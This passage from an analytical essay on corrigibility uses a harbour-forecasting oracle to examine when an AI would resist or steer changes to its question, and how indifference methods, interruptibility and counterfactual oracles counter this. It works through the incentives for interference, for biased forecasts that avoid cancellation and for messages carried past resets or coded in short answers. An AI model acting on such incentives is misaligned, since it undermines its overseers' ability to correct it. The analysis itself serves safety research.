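| New question | Fixed-question objective | Current-question objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships only | Resists: 0.50, against 0.30 from accepting | Accepts: 0.75, against 0.725 from interfering |
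| Ships in each month | Accepts: 0.80, against 0.75 from interfering | Resists: 0.60, against 0.50 from accepting |
| Will any ship call? | Resists: 0.35, against 0 from accepting | Tries to bring it about: 0.84, against 0.80 from leaving the question alone |

Neither a fixed-question objective nor a current-question objective distinguishes a clarification from a replacement. Under a current-question objective, the oracle's preference depends on how hard the new question is, whether or not the authority meant cargo ships from the start.

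An oracle with a fixed-question objective has reason to protect its question, even from the asker. An oracle with a current-question objective would accept many corrections without resisting, as long as the new question is not much harder, but it also has reason to steer the asker towards whatever is easiest to answer. The harbour authority would probably notice if it found itself asking whether any ship would call, but it would be less likely to notice a series of small simplifications, especially if it had agreed to each one for a plausible reason.

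## The view that an oracle would have no reason or no means to resist

An oracle that defends a hard question and one that tries to get an easier question both stand to gain from getting their way, and both have some means of influencing the choice of question. Some critics argue that an oracle need not care which question it has. Others accept that it might care, but think its designers can prevent it from influencing the choice.

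The condition for resistance, p(V − W) > k, separates these two replies. The difference V − W is the oracle's *incentive*, the expected score it would lose if the change went through. The probability p is its *opportunity*, the chance that interfering would prevent the change. The condition fails if either is zero, but removing the incentive is safer because the oracle then has no reason to resist, even if it later acquires the means. An oracle that lacks only the opportunity may resist once someone gives it more tools or it finds a route that its designers overlooked.

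### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument for goal-content integrity itself. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines its subject the same way they define means-rationality. Omohundro and Bostrom can rely only on means-rationality, because their conclusion is supposed to hold for a superintelligence with almost any final goal, however pointless.

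An agent is means-irrational if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Once it abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't means-irrational for neglecting it. Southan and colleagues conclude that abandoning a goal never makes an agent means-irrational. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday, when refusing cake can't frustrate any goal she still has.

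Suppose the harbour authority tells its oracle on Monday that engineers will retrain it on Thursday to forecast only cargo ships. Until then, the oracle works on forecasting the total number of ships. After that, it no longer has this goal, so ignoring the total doesn't conflict with anything it is trying to do. On this view, an oracle that lets the engineers go ahead has made no mistake about how to achieve its goals.

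Southan and colleagues claim only that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. Keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't deny this. They also set aside other reasons for keeping a goal, such as that a person might be worse off without it or might think it wrong to become someone who acts differently. Neither reason can support Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which is meant to cover machines that have no well-being and no moral beliefs.

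The obvious reply is that the oracle can act before the change, while it still has the goal. On Monday it wants an accurate forecast of the total, and it can foresee that the retraining will prevent one. If it could stop the retraining and doesn't, it seems to have failed to take a necessary means to its goal. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally goes wrong when it lets itself lose a means it will need later. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time the failure occurs.

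The exception is hard to defend in the harbour case. Suppose the authority instead warns the oracle on Monday that on Thursday it will delete the port records needed for the forecast. Whether it stands to lose the records or the goal, the oracle knows on Monday that there will be no forecast of the total unless it acts. Southan and colleagues would say that means-rationality requires it to save the records but not the goal. The two cases differ only in what the oracle will want on Friday, and it is unclear why that should affect a choice it makes on Monday in pursuit of the goal it has then. An agent is means-irrational because it passes up a necessary means, not because it fails, since a rational agent can also fail through bad luck. An oracle that did nothing to keep its goal would therefore already be irrational on Monday.

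Part of the disagreement is about what it takes to have a goal. Southan and colleagues count anything an agent pursues for its own sake as a goal. Some of their critics think that having a goal also involves judging the future by it, so knowingly giving it up is close to a contradiction. Decision theory gives the critics some support. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers agents whose basic desires are selected at random and finds that instrumental rationality biases their choices towards preserving those desires. This doesn't show that rationality requires agents to preserve their desires, but the bias is enough to give designers a reason to worry.

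We can predict that an oracle would resist without settling what rationality requires. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states the standard argument as a claim about a mechanism: a system fixated on maximizing a utility function never chooses an action it expects to alter that function. The harbour oracle with a fixed-question objective is such a system. It compares 0.50 from interfering with 0.3 from accepting the cargo question, and interferes because 0.50 is larger. If Southan and colleagues are right, a different oracle could accept the change without being irrational. That would undermine the claim that every sufficiently rational system will protect its goals, but it wouldn't change what this oracle does.

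The timing objection also doesn't apply to many ordinary cancellations. If the authority closes the file on the quay but never retrains the oracle, the oracle still has the goal of forecasting the total on Friday and has lost only its chance to be scored on it. That loss is like losing the port records, so even on the view of Southan and colleagues, means-rationality gives the oracle a reason to prevent the cancellation.

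### A predictor with no goal about its question

An oracle may also have no goal about its question, in which case it would have no reason to resist a change to it. A trained predictor takes an input and returns an output. If someone rewords the question, the predictor receives a different input and returns a different output.

The most developed version of this idea is "Scientist AI", a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), their paper on the design, argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). The design leaves out goal-directedness and restricts affordances to reduce both incentive and opportunity. Bengio and his collaborators acknowledge that agentic behaviour could still arise unexpectedly in several subtle ways.

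Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal account. Their predictor, Q, receives a statement y and some background information x, and estimates how probable y is given x. Its target is

P₀(y | x, D)

where P₀ is a broad prior distribution over ways the world might work and D is a fixed set of training data. For the harbour, y might be "more than 5,000 ships will call next year". If the authority switches to cargo ships, it sends a different y and gets a different probability back. If it cancels the question, it simply doesn't run the predictor. The predictor is also *stateless*, which means that its output depends only on the current query and that it keeps no memory of earlier ones.

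The training objective is an average of losses over many queries, so switching from one harbour question to the other after training doesn't change it. If someone later counts the ships, the count may become an ordinary observation in the data for a future training run, but nobody uses it to reward or penalize the predictor that made the forecast. The fixed-question and current-question objectives apply only to an oracle that has a score to gain or lose, and this predictor has none.

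Bengio and colleagues' central requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, which forbids any training signal that favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. It could correctly report that a forecast of 4,000 ships would probably lead the authority to abandon the quay and withdraw its question, and still have no reason to report a different number.

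The formal definition uses rearrangements of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when the future and the query are rearranged together in this way. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal target has this property. They illustrate it with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where the predictor's announced probability of a right step influences the actual probability. Because left and right are mirror images, if the predictor announces a 60% chance of a right step when the marker is at +3, it must announce 40% at −3. This symmetry rules out steering the marker towards +5, which would require pushing it right from both places, but it allows steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

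This limitation matters when the outcome is whether an asker keeps a question. Keeping the harbour question and dropping it are exactly interchangeable only if they are equally likely given the past. If the authority is 90% likely to keep the question, no permitted rearrangement swaps the two outcomes, and the property gives weaker protection against a predictor that favours one of them. The requirement also applies to the training process, and a predictor that is still making errors needn't have the property itself.

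The design also tries to keep the predictor from picking up goals from human writing. Bengio and colleagues think that a model trained to imitate people may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. People often object when someone interrupts their work, and a model could learn to do the same without calculating that it would gain anything. They propose labelling measurements, proofs and the results of computations in the training data as facts, and most other text as a particular person's statement. The predictor would then treat a worker's complaint about an abandoned project as something to explain. The paper states what this labelling must achieve but doesn't give a finished method.

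### What the safety argument for predictors assumes

Even a training process with no signal in favour of scheming might produce a schemer by accident. Rubi and Johannes raised a related problem about ordinary oracles, whose training data may fit several objectives equally well. Bengio and colleagues respond with a bound:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. Training can multiply that share by at most C. With invented figures of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper proves the bound from its assumptions, but it gives no measured values for R or C and argues only informally that they are small.

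The argument that R is small depends on the harm being difficult to bring about. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. As a simplified example, suppose a plan needs ten answers to be wrong in particular ways, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong in the right way. One predictor in 10²⁰ will give all ten wrong answers, compared with one in a hundred if the plan needs only one.

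A single biased answer may be enough to keep a question from being withdrawn. For example, a forecast slightly more favourable to the quay could persuade the authority to continue with it. The bound therefore supports the claim that a predictor is unlikely to run a long campaign to control its askers, but it gives much less assurance against a small bias in one answer. Bengio and colleagues also say it does not cover one-off honest mistakes.

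The main objection to this approach is that training might produce a planner inside the predictor that aims to complete its task, even though nobody asked for one. Such a planner could treat the current question as something to finish. Bengio and colleagues answer that a dangerous planner would have to be visible in the explanations the system gives for its estimates, or else make a coordinated pattern of errors, which training would penalize. They accept that the system might hold beliefs it can't express in language, and they don't claim to have a way to extract all of a model's knowledge.

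The reply applies more strongly to systems that aren't trained only to match fixed data. In reinforcement learning, if the reward depends on finishing a task, training may favour whatever helps to finish it, including ignoring an interruption. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that his predictor isn't trained by reinforcement learning. He and his colleagues also warn that training it on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude. The claim that a new input simply produces a new answer is therefore plausible for a predictor trained only to match fixed data, but it doesn't apply to every system that answers questions.

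The argument also doesn't automatically carry over to a larger system built around a predictor. Bengio and colleagues put any necessary agency into a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that decides which queries to make and which answers to release. They want people to be able to read and audit its criteria. Suppose the authority asks whether it will still want the ship forecast in June. If the published answer is "probably", the authority may keep the project going, and if it is "probably not", the authority may give up. Either answer could prove accurate once published. The scaffold chooses between them in such cases, so it could introduce a preference for keeping questions from being withdrawn even if the predictor has none. LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, notes that the safety case doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, which are a focus of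 its current research.

### Resets, time limits and short lists of answers

Even if an oracle has a stake in its question, its designers can limit what it remembers, how much time it has and what it can output. Early work on oracles proposed several such limits, some of which affect the oracle's incentive to resist and others only its opportunity.

A *reset* returns the oracle to its starting state after each answer, so it can't remember a plan and continue it in a later run. But a reset doesn't change how the present question is scored, so it removes later opportunities to resist without removing any reason to do so. The harbour oracle answers in January, and the authority scores the answer at the end of the year. If the oracle is reset in January, it can't argue against a cancellation in June, but it could have included that argument in its January answer.

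Information can also carry over despite a reset. If the authority's staff paste last week's answer into this week's question, the fresh copy of the oracle can read what the earlier copy wrote. Since both copies have the same objective, a remark that looks harmless to the staff could work as an instruction to the fresh copy. Bengio and colleagues rely on statelessness only as an additional protection against plans that need memory, and their setup still allows the surrounding system to give the predictor a history of past queries.

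A *time limit* can restrict how long the oracle may compute. This reduces its opportunity to resist, because it has less time to work out how its askers will react. A limit can also shorten how long a question is pending, if the askers require a quick answer and choose questions that people can score soon afterwards. The oracle would still lose as much if someone cancelled the question, but they would have less time to do so.

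How long a question is pending can affect whether the oracle takes precautions. Suppose the harbour oracle has a fixed-question objective, receives 0 for a cancelled question, and puts the chance of cancellation at 2% a month. Over twelve months the risk is about 22%, which lowers its expected score of 0.8 by 0.17. If it can halve that risk by making the quay sound essential, it gains about 0.09, which is more than the usual 0.05 it loses by doing so. If the question is pending for only one month, halving the risk gains it 0.008, so the same precaution isn't worth taking. It would still have reason to take one that lowered its score by less than 0.008.

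A *low-bandwidth oracle*, in Armstrong and O'Rorke's terminology, can choose only from a short list of answers. Picking one company out of five, for example, conveys about 2.3 bits of information, which is too little to argue against withdrawing the question. This severely limits the oracle's opportunity to resist but doesn't eliminate it, because people react to the choice itself.

Suppose the authority asks the oracle to choose a range for the number of ships. A correct choice scores 1, and a wrong choice or a cancelled question scores 0. The oracle thinks the total is 50% likely to be in the 4,000s and 40% likely to be in the 5,000s. It also expects that if it chooses the 4,000s, there is a 30% chance that the authority will give up on the quay and cancel the question, whatever the true total. If it chooses the 5,000s, the authority will carry on. Choosing the 4,000s has an expected score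 of

0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

and choosing the 5,000s has an expected score of 0.40. The oracle therefore does better by giving the answer it considers less likely. If the authority committed itself to counting the ships and scoring the answer whether or not it still wanted the forecast, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.40, and the oracle would have reason to be honest. That commitment removes an incentive, which shortening the list can't do.

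Several short answers can also add up to a longer message. An oracle that picks from five companies twenty times can produce about 95 trillion different sequences, or about 46 bits. That is very little, but it would be enough for a message in a simple code, and a longer series would allow more.

This is one reason for *episodic reward*, which confines the objective to a single episode (in Armstrong and O'Rorke's version, the next output). An oracle with this objective gains nothing from a better score next week, so it has no incentive to give up accuracy now to get easier questions later. Unlike a reset or a short list, episodic reward removes an incentive, but only the one that concerns later episodes. The range-choosing oracle's objective covers only one answer and its score, and it still has reason to prevent the authority from cancelling its question.

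Episodic reward works best when an episode contains a single answer and nothing can affect the score afterwards. If the asker withdraws the question before the answer, the oracle hasn't yet produced any output it could use to object. If the asker loses interest after the score is final, the oracle's score can't change. A quickly checked arithmetic question comes close to this, but the year-long harbour question doesn't. Even in the best case, designers control the reward but can't be certain that the trained system cares only about the episode, because a system that cares about later scores may behave exactly the same during training.

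### Oracles that work on a question for hours

Early papers on oracles mostly described a system that receives a question and sends back a message. Some current systems research a question for hours, searching for documents, running code and saving notes before they answer. This gives the people asking more time to change their minds, and gives the systems more ways to respond if they do.

Each of the usual limits is weaker in this setting. A reset after the answer comes only when the work is over. A short list of permitted answers doesn't restrict the searches, programs and messages that come before the final choice. Confining the reward to one episode still gives the system a reason to protect that reward, and the episode may include hundreds of actions it could use to do so. If a user sends a correction halfway through, the system might submit an answer to the old question before opening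 the message. It might also save notes where a later run would find them. Finding out whether systems do these things requires experiments.

Long tasks can also increase the incentive, because the work already done may be useless for a new question. Suppose the harbour oracle has four hours for its research and would expect a score of 0.8 on either the original question or a replacement if it had the full time. After three hours, the authority changes the question. With one hour left, the oracle expects only 0.4 on the new question. Under a current-question objective, interfering gives it

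0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.55

which is better than the 0.4 it expects from accepting. If the authority had made the same change at the start, the oracle would have expected 0.8 from accepting and 0.75 from interfering, so it would have accepted. The authority could remove this particular incentive by restarting the clock whenever it changes the question, provided that the extra time restores the expected score to 0.8. Restarting the clock wouldn't help with a fixed-question objective, which gives no credit for the new answer however long the oracle has to prepare it.

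Bengio and colleagues let their system use tools only if each call helps reduce error on the current query, the result reaches the predictor only as information, and training doesn't teach the predictor to steer the world through its calls. These conditions are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring a stake in the outcome. But a component that chooses tool calls to improve the current answer still has a task to complete, and someone has to decide what it does when the query changes. If the scaffold is ordinary code, a programmer can write an instruction to stop the search, discard the old query and start again, and an auditor can check that the instruction is there. If the whole system instead learned to manage its research by being rewarded for finished answers, there may be no such instruction to check.

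## Objectives that make the oracle indifferent to a change of question

An oracle is *indifferent* to an event, such as the cancellation of its question, if it expects the same score whether or not the event occurs. An indifferent oracle has no reason to resist the change, even if it has a stake in its question. Designers could penalize interference instead, but Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* against relying on penalties. A penalized system still has reason to search for ways of influencing people that the penalty's definition misses, and they would rather build a system that never runs this search.

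### Paying the oracle for the score it gives up

The best-known method comes from Stuart Armstrong, and Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, trace it to a report he wrote in 2010. When someone changes the system's objective, the system receives a compensating reward equal to the expected score it loses. For an oracle, let V be its expected score if the question stays the same and N its expected score on the new question if it changes. After a change, the oracle receives V − N in addition to its score on the new question.

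In the harbour example, the oracle then receives a reward of 0.8 if its question is cancelled. If it interferes, it gets 0.8 whether it succeeds or fails, minus the usual 0.05 for interfering. That leaves 0.75, so it does better by accepting the cancellation. If the question is switched to cargo ships, the compensating reward is only 0.05, because the oracle already expects 0.75 from the new question.

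The adjustment can also be negative. The oracle expects 0.98 on the trivial question "Will any ship call?", so it loses 0.18 if the authority asks that instead. This removes the incentive it had under a current-question objective to get the trivial question asked.

| What the authority does | Expected score on the new question | Payment | Total if the oracle accepts | Total if it interferes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
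| Cancels the question | none | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Asks about cargo ships only | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Asks for monthly forecasts | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Asks whether any ship will call | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The last column is the same throughout because the chance of success, p, drops out of the calculation. With k as the cost of interfering, the oracle expects

pV + (1 − p)(N + V − N) − k = V − k

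which is less than V whenever interfering costs anything at all. Even an oracle that was certain to succeed would have no reason to try.

The compensatory reward leaves the oracle with an incentive to answer the new question accurately, because it depends on the score the oracle expected before answering, not the score it then earns. An oracle that switches to the question about cargo ships gets 0.05 whatever it answers, so it still does best by reporting its true expectation. If the authority instead added whatever was needed to bring the final score to 0.8, the oracle would have no reason to answer well.

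Soares and colleagues prove the corresponding results for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its utility is U_N if they leave the button alone and U_S + f if they press it, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

and a is the agent's first action. Soares and colleagues show that this agent shuts down when the programmers press the button. They also show that it won't accept any loss of U_N, however small, just to make a press more or less likely. A fixed score for shutting down doesn't achieve this. If the score is too low, the agent will pay to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will pay to cause one.

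For the harbour oracle, any fixed cancellation score from 0.7 to 0.9 was enough to deter interference when the penalty for interfering was 0.05. With a penalty of only 0.01, the range would shrink to between 0.78 and 0.82. A cancellation score that exactly matches the expected score on each question works with any penalty.

### Where the size of the payment comes from

The oracle's expected score can change while a question is pending. Suppose again that the harbour has an unusually busy year, and that by November the oracle expects its January forecast to score −0.22. If the authority had fixed the score for a cancellation at 0.8 in January, the oracle would now gain 1.02 from being cancelled. Soares and colleagues describe the same problem in an agent that is indifferent to shutdown until it wins the lottery and has more to lose. The score for a cancellation therefore has to match the oracle's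 current expected score, which in November is −0.22.

The designers could estimate the expected score themselves, but a bad estimate brings the incentive back. If they award 0.6 for a cancellation when the oracle expects 0.8 from its question, it expects 0.65 from interfering and 0.6 from accepting the cancellation. They could also ask the oracle what score it expects, but it would then have reason to exaggerate. If it claimed to expect a perfect 1, it would gain 0.2 from a cancellation.

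Soares and colleagues avoid both problems on paper by defining the compensating reward in terms of the agent's own probabilities, which needn't be accurate. An overconfident oracle that expects 0.9 but would earn 0.5 is still indifferent if a cancellation gives it 0.9, because indifference depends on what it expects. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) write in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that such methods work even when people don't otherwise fully understand the implications of the agent's reward. But someone has to connect the compensating reward to the system's real expectations, and it is not obvious how to read these from a trained network. An error in doing so would leave the oracle with a preference that its designers believed they had removed.

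Even when the payment for a press is exactly right, it can give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. Suppose it builds an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button now stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected score given no press is 10. The payment for a press matches that figure, so the agent gets 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails. They call this "managing the news", because the agent behaves as if shutting down after bad news could prevent the bad news.

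An oracle could do something similar with a forecast. The oracle described earlier faces equal chances of 4,000 and 6,000 ships and can get its question cancelled whenever its forecast is wrong. When a cancellation scored 0, it expected 0.5 from dishonestly reporting 4,000. The indifference payment doubles that to 1, because the question stands only if the forecast is right, which scores 1, and a cancellation now earns the same score.

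The forecast can be wrong even if the oracle doesn't try to influence the authority. Suppose the authority will withdraw the question if the large shipping company stays away, which would leave the total at 4,000 ships. The question then stands only if the company comes and the total is 6,000. An indifferent oracle plans as if the question will stand, so it forecasts 6,000, which is 1,000 above its true expectation.

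Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might repair this fault, but leave the details to future work. The agent would then work out what it would have scored if nobody had pressed the button, with everything else the same. If the oracle has already answered, the authority can often give it that score by counting the ships despite the cancellation. A forecast of 6,000 then scores −3 when the total is 4,000, whether or not the question is cancelled, and the oracle again does best by reporting 5,000. This solution also needs no estimate of what the oracle expected, but it doesn't work for every question. If the authority asks how many ships will use the new quay and then decides not to build it, there will be no ships to count.

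### Planning as if the question will stand

Designers can also leave the score alone and change how the system plans. The agents in Claim 2 of Everitt and colleagues judge the future by their present reward function and foresee changes to it. Everitt and colleagues call an agent *time-inconsistency-ignoring* if it judges the future in the same way but disregards such changes when it plans. It chooses each action as if all its later actions would pursue its present reward function. When the function does change, the agent acts on the new one and plans in the same way.

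Their Claim 3 is that these agents have no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, provided that it is private and state-based, as Claim 2 also assumes. Claim 3 drops Claim 2's requirement that the function be uninformative about the future, because the agent plans as if it would never see later versions of the function and so can't expect to learn from them. Claim 3 is firmer than Claims 1 and 2 because it depends on a missing path in the causal influence diagram, which can rule out a goal.

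In the world of rocks and diamonds, an optimal agent of this kind starts with the mistaken reward for rocks, but it doesn't avoid the user or touch the squares that flip the weights. It meets the user, receives the corrected weights and gathers diamonds. This result depends on the user's square being next to the agent's starting square. An agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward function has no reason to seek out the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, it could carry on collecting rocks.

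A harbour oracle that planned this way would act as if it were going to keep forecasting the total, so it would expect 0.8 from the original question even if it knew that the authority would switch to cargo ships on Thursday. Interfering would only lose it 0.05. On Thursday it would start forecasting cargo ships. Planning this way also avoids the biased forecast of 6,000, at least if the authority will count the ships in any case. The oracle still considers futures in which someone withdraws the question, and ignores only the withdrawal's effect on its own objective.

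The protection covers changes to the objective, but a cancellation may also change the world. If the authority cancels the question by closing the port records or abandoning the count, the oracle can foresee that it won't be credited with an accurate forecast, and Claim 3 doesn't rule out that it would resist. The method also removes the protection against accidents that comes from foreseeing changes, so the harbour oracle would be just as indifferent if an intruder rewrote its question.

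### Learning from interruptions

Everitt and colleagues take the idea of ignoring future changes from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which studies what a system learns when people repeatedly stop it. In its example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The shutdowns make outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

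Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the system's behaviour instead of as part of its surroundings. They call a system *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions, it learns to act as though there will be no more. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, has this property in a finite environment where the system can reach every state from every other and keeps exploring. Q-learning values each action by assuming that the best available action will follow, whatever the system does next. SARSA values an action by what actually follows, so forced stops lower its estimate of the actions that led to them. SARSA is therefore not safely interruptible in its standard form, but they show that a simple modification makes it so.

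The proof requires the stop button to fail occasionally while the system is learning, because a system that people always stopped at the same point could never learn what lies beyond it. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, with its constant set to 1, the failure rate falls toward zero as learning continues, but it is still about 14% after a thousand steps and 7% after a million.

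The result suggests that an oracle can be trained to research a question over many steps without learning to avoid interruptions. Even if users often withdrew questions halfway, a Q-learning system could still learn to value each search as if it would run to completion. But the theorem concerns what a system learns from many interruptions, and a capable planner might work out what it stands to lose the first time someone tries to withdraw its question. Everitt and colleagues note that Orseau and Armstrong do not spell out how their definition affects an agent's incentives, which Claim 3 addresses more directly.

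### Updating the objective of a running system

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies a similar idea to a system whose owners expect to correct it while it runs. The system has an input terminal where people can enter an improved reward function. To choose an action, the system builds a *planning world*, a model designed to differ from reality in some respect. It finds the best action in the planning world, then takes that action in the real world.

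Holtman starts with an unsafe version whose planning world is realistic. The system's reward function counts paperclips, and it can either make ten paperclips or type into its terminal a new reward function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step. Typing earns no immediate reward but an enormous one afterwards, so the system chooses to type. Fighting for the terminal would be worthwhile even with a 1% chance of winning.

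In the safer version, the planning world calculates all later rewards with the function that is on the terminal now. Typing in a new function earns nothing at once and nothing extra later, so the system makes paperclips. If people enter a new function in the real world, the system uses it the next time it plans. Holtman calls a system indifferent to a signal if its expected utility in the planning world stays the same whatever determines that signal. His earlier design produced the same behaviour by adding a complicated balancing term to the reward, much like Armstrong's payment. He prefers the planning world because it makes the safety properties easier to see.

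A system can be indifferent to the signal from the terminal and still have a use for the terminal itself. In Holtman's example, a system takes the terminal apart for scrap metal to make more paperclips. An oracle could cause similar damage by taking up people's time. Suppose the clerk who passes corrections to the harbour oracle also retrieves port records for it. The oracle might request so many records that the clerk never has time to send the correction. The oracle would be indifferent to the correction, but the authority still couldn't change the question. Holtman's remedy is to give the system an easier source of metal. The authority could likewise have one person handle corrections and another handle records.

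The difference between the planning world and reality can also cause trouble. In one of Holtman's earlier simulations, the modelled people attack the system because the terminal in their world doesn't work. A harbour oracle that planned to keep forecasting the total after the authority asked about cargo ships instead might likewise predict angry staff and act on that prediction, even though in reality it would follow the new question and nobody would be angry. Holtman accepts that such indirect incentives remain and argues for several layers of protection, since no single method removes all the risk.

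### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads its answer

The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke propose in their paper on oracles, removes a different incentive. It is meant to stop an oracle from using its answers to manipulate the people who read them. After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally triggers an *erasure*. People then never see the answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down at once, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

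R = I_E S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S(F, o) is a proper score for the answer o when the true value is F. Since only erased answers earn anything, the oracle does best by reporting its expectation of F given an erasure. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it can't influence F.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When they erased a prediction, the company's profit was a fixed number. When they published it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. An oracle scored on its published predictions could have reached perfect accuracy by predicting 10.5, because publishing that prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5. Their oracle learned only from erased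 predictions, and its error on these fell to zero, while its error on published predictions did not. The experiment shows that the reward works as intended in a simple simulation, but the network could not influence which question it faced.

The paper is about manipulation through answers and doesn't consider cancellation, so the following analysis of its design is not Armstrong and O'Rourke's. The oracle's stake in its question depends on the stage at which the authority changes its mind.

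Cancelling a question before the oracle answers can still lower its expected score. Suppose that 1 answer in 100 is erased and that the harbour oracle expects to score 0.8 if this happens. A pending question then adds 0.008 to its expected score, which it loses if the question is cancelled and scored at 0. An oracle whose only output is its answer cannot object at this stage, but a system that can send messages during its research can, because people read those messages whether or not an erasure follows. Even a small fixed penalty for sending messages could outweigh the small gain from objecting. But if the only penalty for interfering is a less accurate answer, that penalty also counts only in an erasure, so the rarity of erasures gives no protection.

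Changing the question is much less of a problem if people read the answer, because the oracle has already shut down with a reward of 0. The authority can then cancel, clarify or replace the question without affecting any score. The oracle also wrote the answer to do well in the case where nobody reads it, so the answer contains no argument for keeping the question unless the oracle had some other reason to include one.

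When an answer is erased, the question stays pending, for up to a year in the harbour example. If the oracle is still running, it can infer that its answer was erased, because it would otherwise have shut down. It now expects the full 0.8, and would lose all of it if the authority cancelled the question and abandoned the count. The oracle can't persuade anyone with its hidden answer, but if the authority gave it new questions while it waited, it could use its answers to those to influence the authority. Suspending the oracle until the score is ready would prevent this.

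The authority has no forecast, so it may want to withdraw the question and ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle an erased question, because the first may anticipate this. The first oracle's answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast, although the design was meant to describe a world without one.

Cancellation can also bias the answers that people do read. Suppose that, after an erasure, the authority stops counting ships whenever the large shipping company stays away. Only the busy years then produce a score, so the oracle does best by forecasting 6,000 ships instead of 5,000, for the same reason as the oracle with the indifference payment. The design makes this fairly easy to avoid, because an automated system does the scoring from a source chosen in advance and can keep counting ships after the staff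 lose interest in the quay.

In Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle, no real question awaits a score. The erasures happen only in the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle chooses the answer that would best predict events in that world, and people in the real world read it. The authority can withdraw its question afterwards without affecting any score. But the system has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, which never happens in its data. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions.

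### Keeping the oracle open to correction

An oracle that doesn't mind being corrected may still do nothing to make correction possible. The Arbital article *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that neither prevents nor causes the use of a switch that changes its goals, and that also wants to keep the switch working. Armstrong's compensatory reward doesn't make an oracle want to maintain the switch.

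Soares and colleagues show this with an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery. They prove that the agent won't design the software to stop the machines when someone presses the shutdown button if doing so means even the slightest loss on its normal task. This holds however low its shutdown utility would be if the machines kept running. The compensation makes up for the poor result after a press, so the agent gains nothing by preparing for one.

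Suppose the harbour oracle can label its notes by type of ship as it works. Labelling lowers its expected score on the original question, about the total, from 0.8 to 0.799, but raises its expected score from 0.4 to 0.75 if the authority later asks about cargo ships instead. An indifferent oracle won't label its notes, because when the question changes, it is given only enough extra points to bring its score up to what it expected on the original question. It would get 0.4 extra points without labels, for a final score of 0.8, but only 0.049 with them, for a final score of 0.799. The authority remains free to change the question, but gets a much worse answer than it would have with labelled notes.

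Carey and Everitt discuss *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The system weighs both a future in which the instruction arrives and one in which it doesn't, and treats their relative probability as beyond its influence. With equal weights, the harbour oracle compares 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 for unlabelled notes with 0.799 + 0.75 = 1.549 for labelled ones, so it labels them. It still has no reason to interfere because, as the system models it, interfering would lower its score without making the change less likely.

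Causal indifference also helps when the system creates other programs to assist it. An oracle that researches a question for hours might start several searches that could continue with the old question after the authority changes it. Carey and Everitt show that a causally indifferent agent avoids creating helpers that would stop it from obeying, if some course of action leaves it able to obey. Holtman, whose system ignores later changes to its objective, considers the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved.

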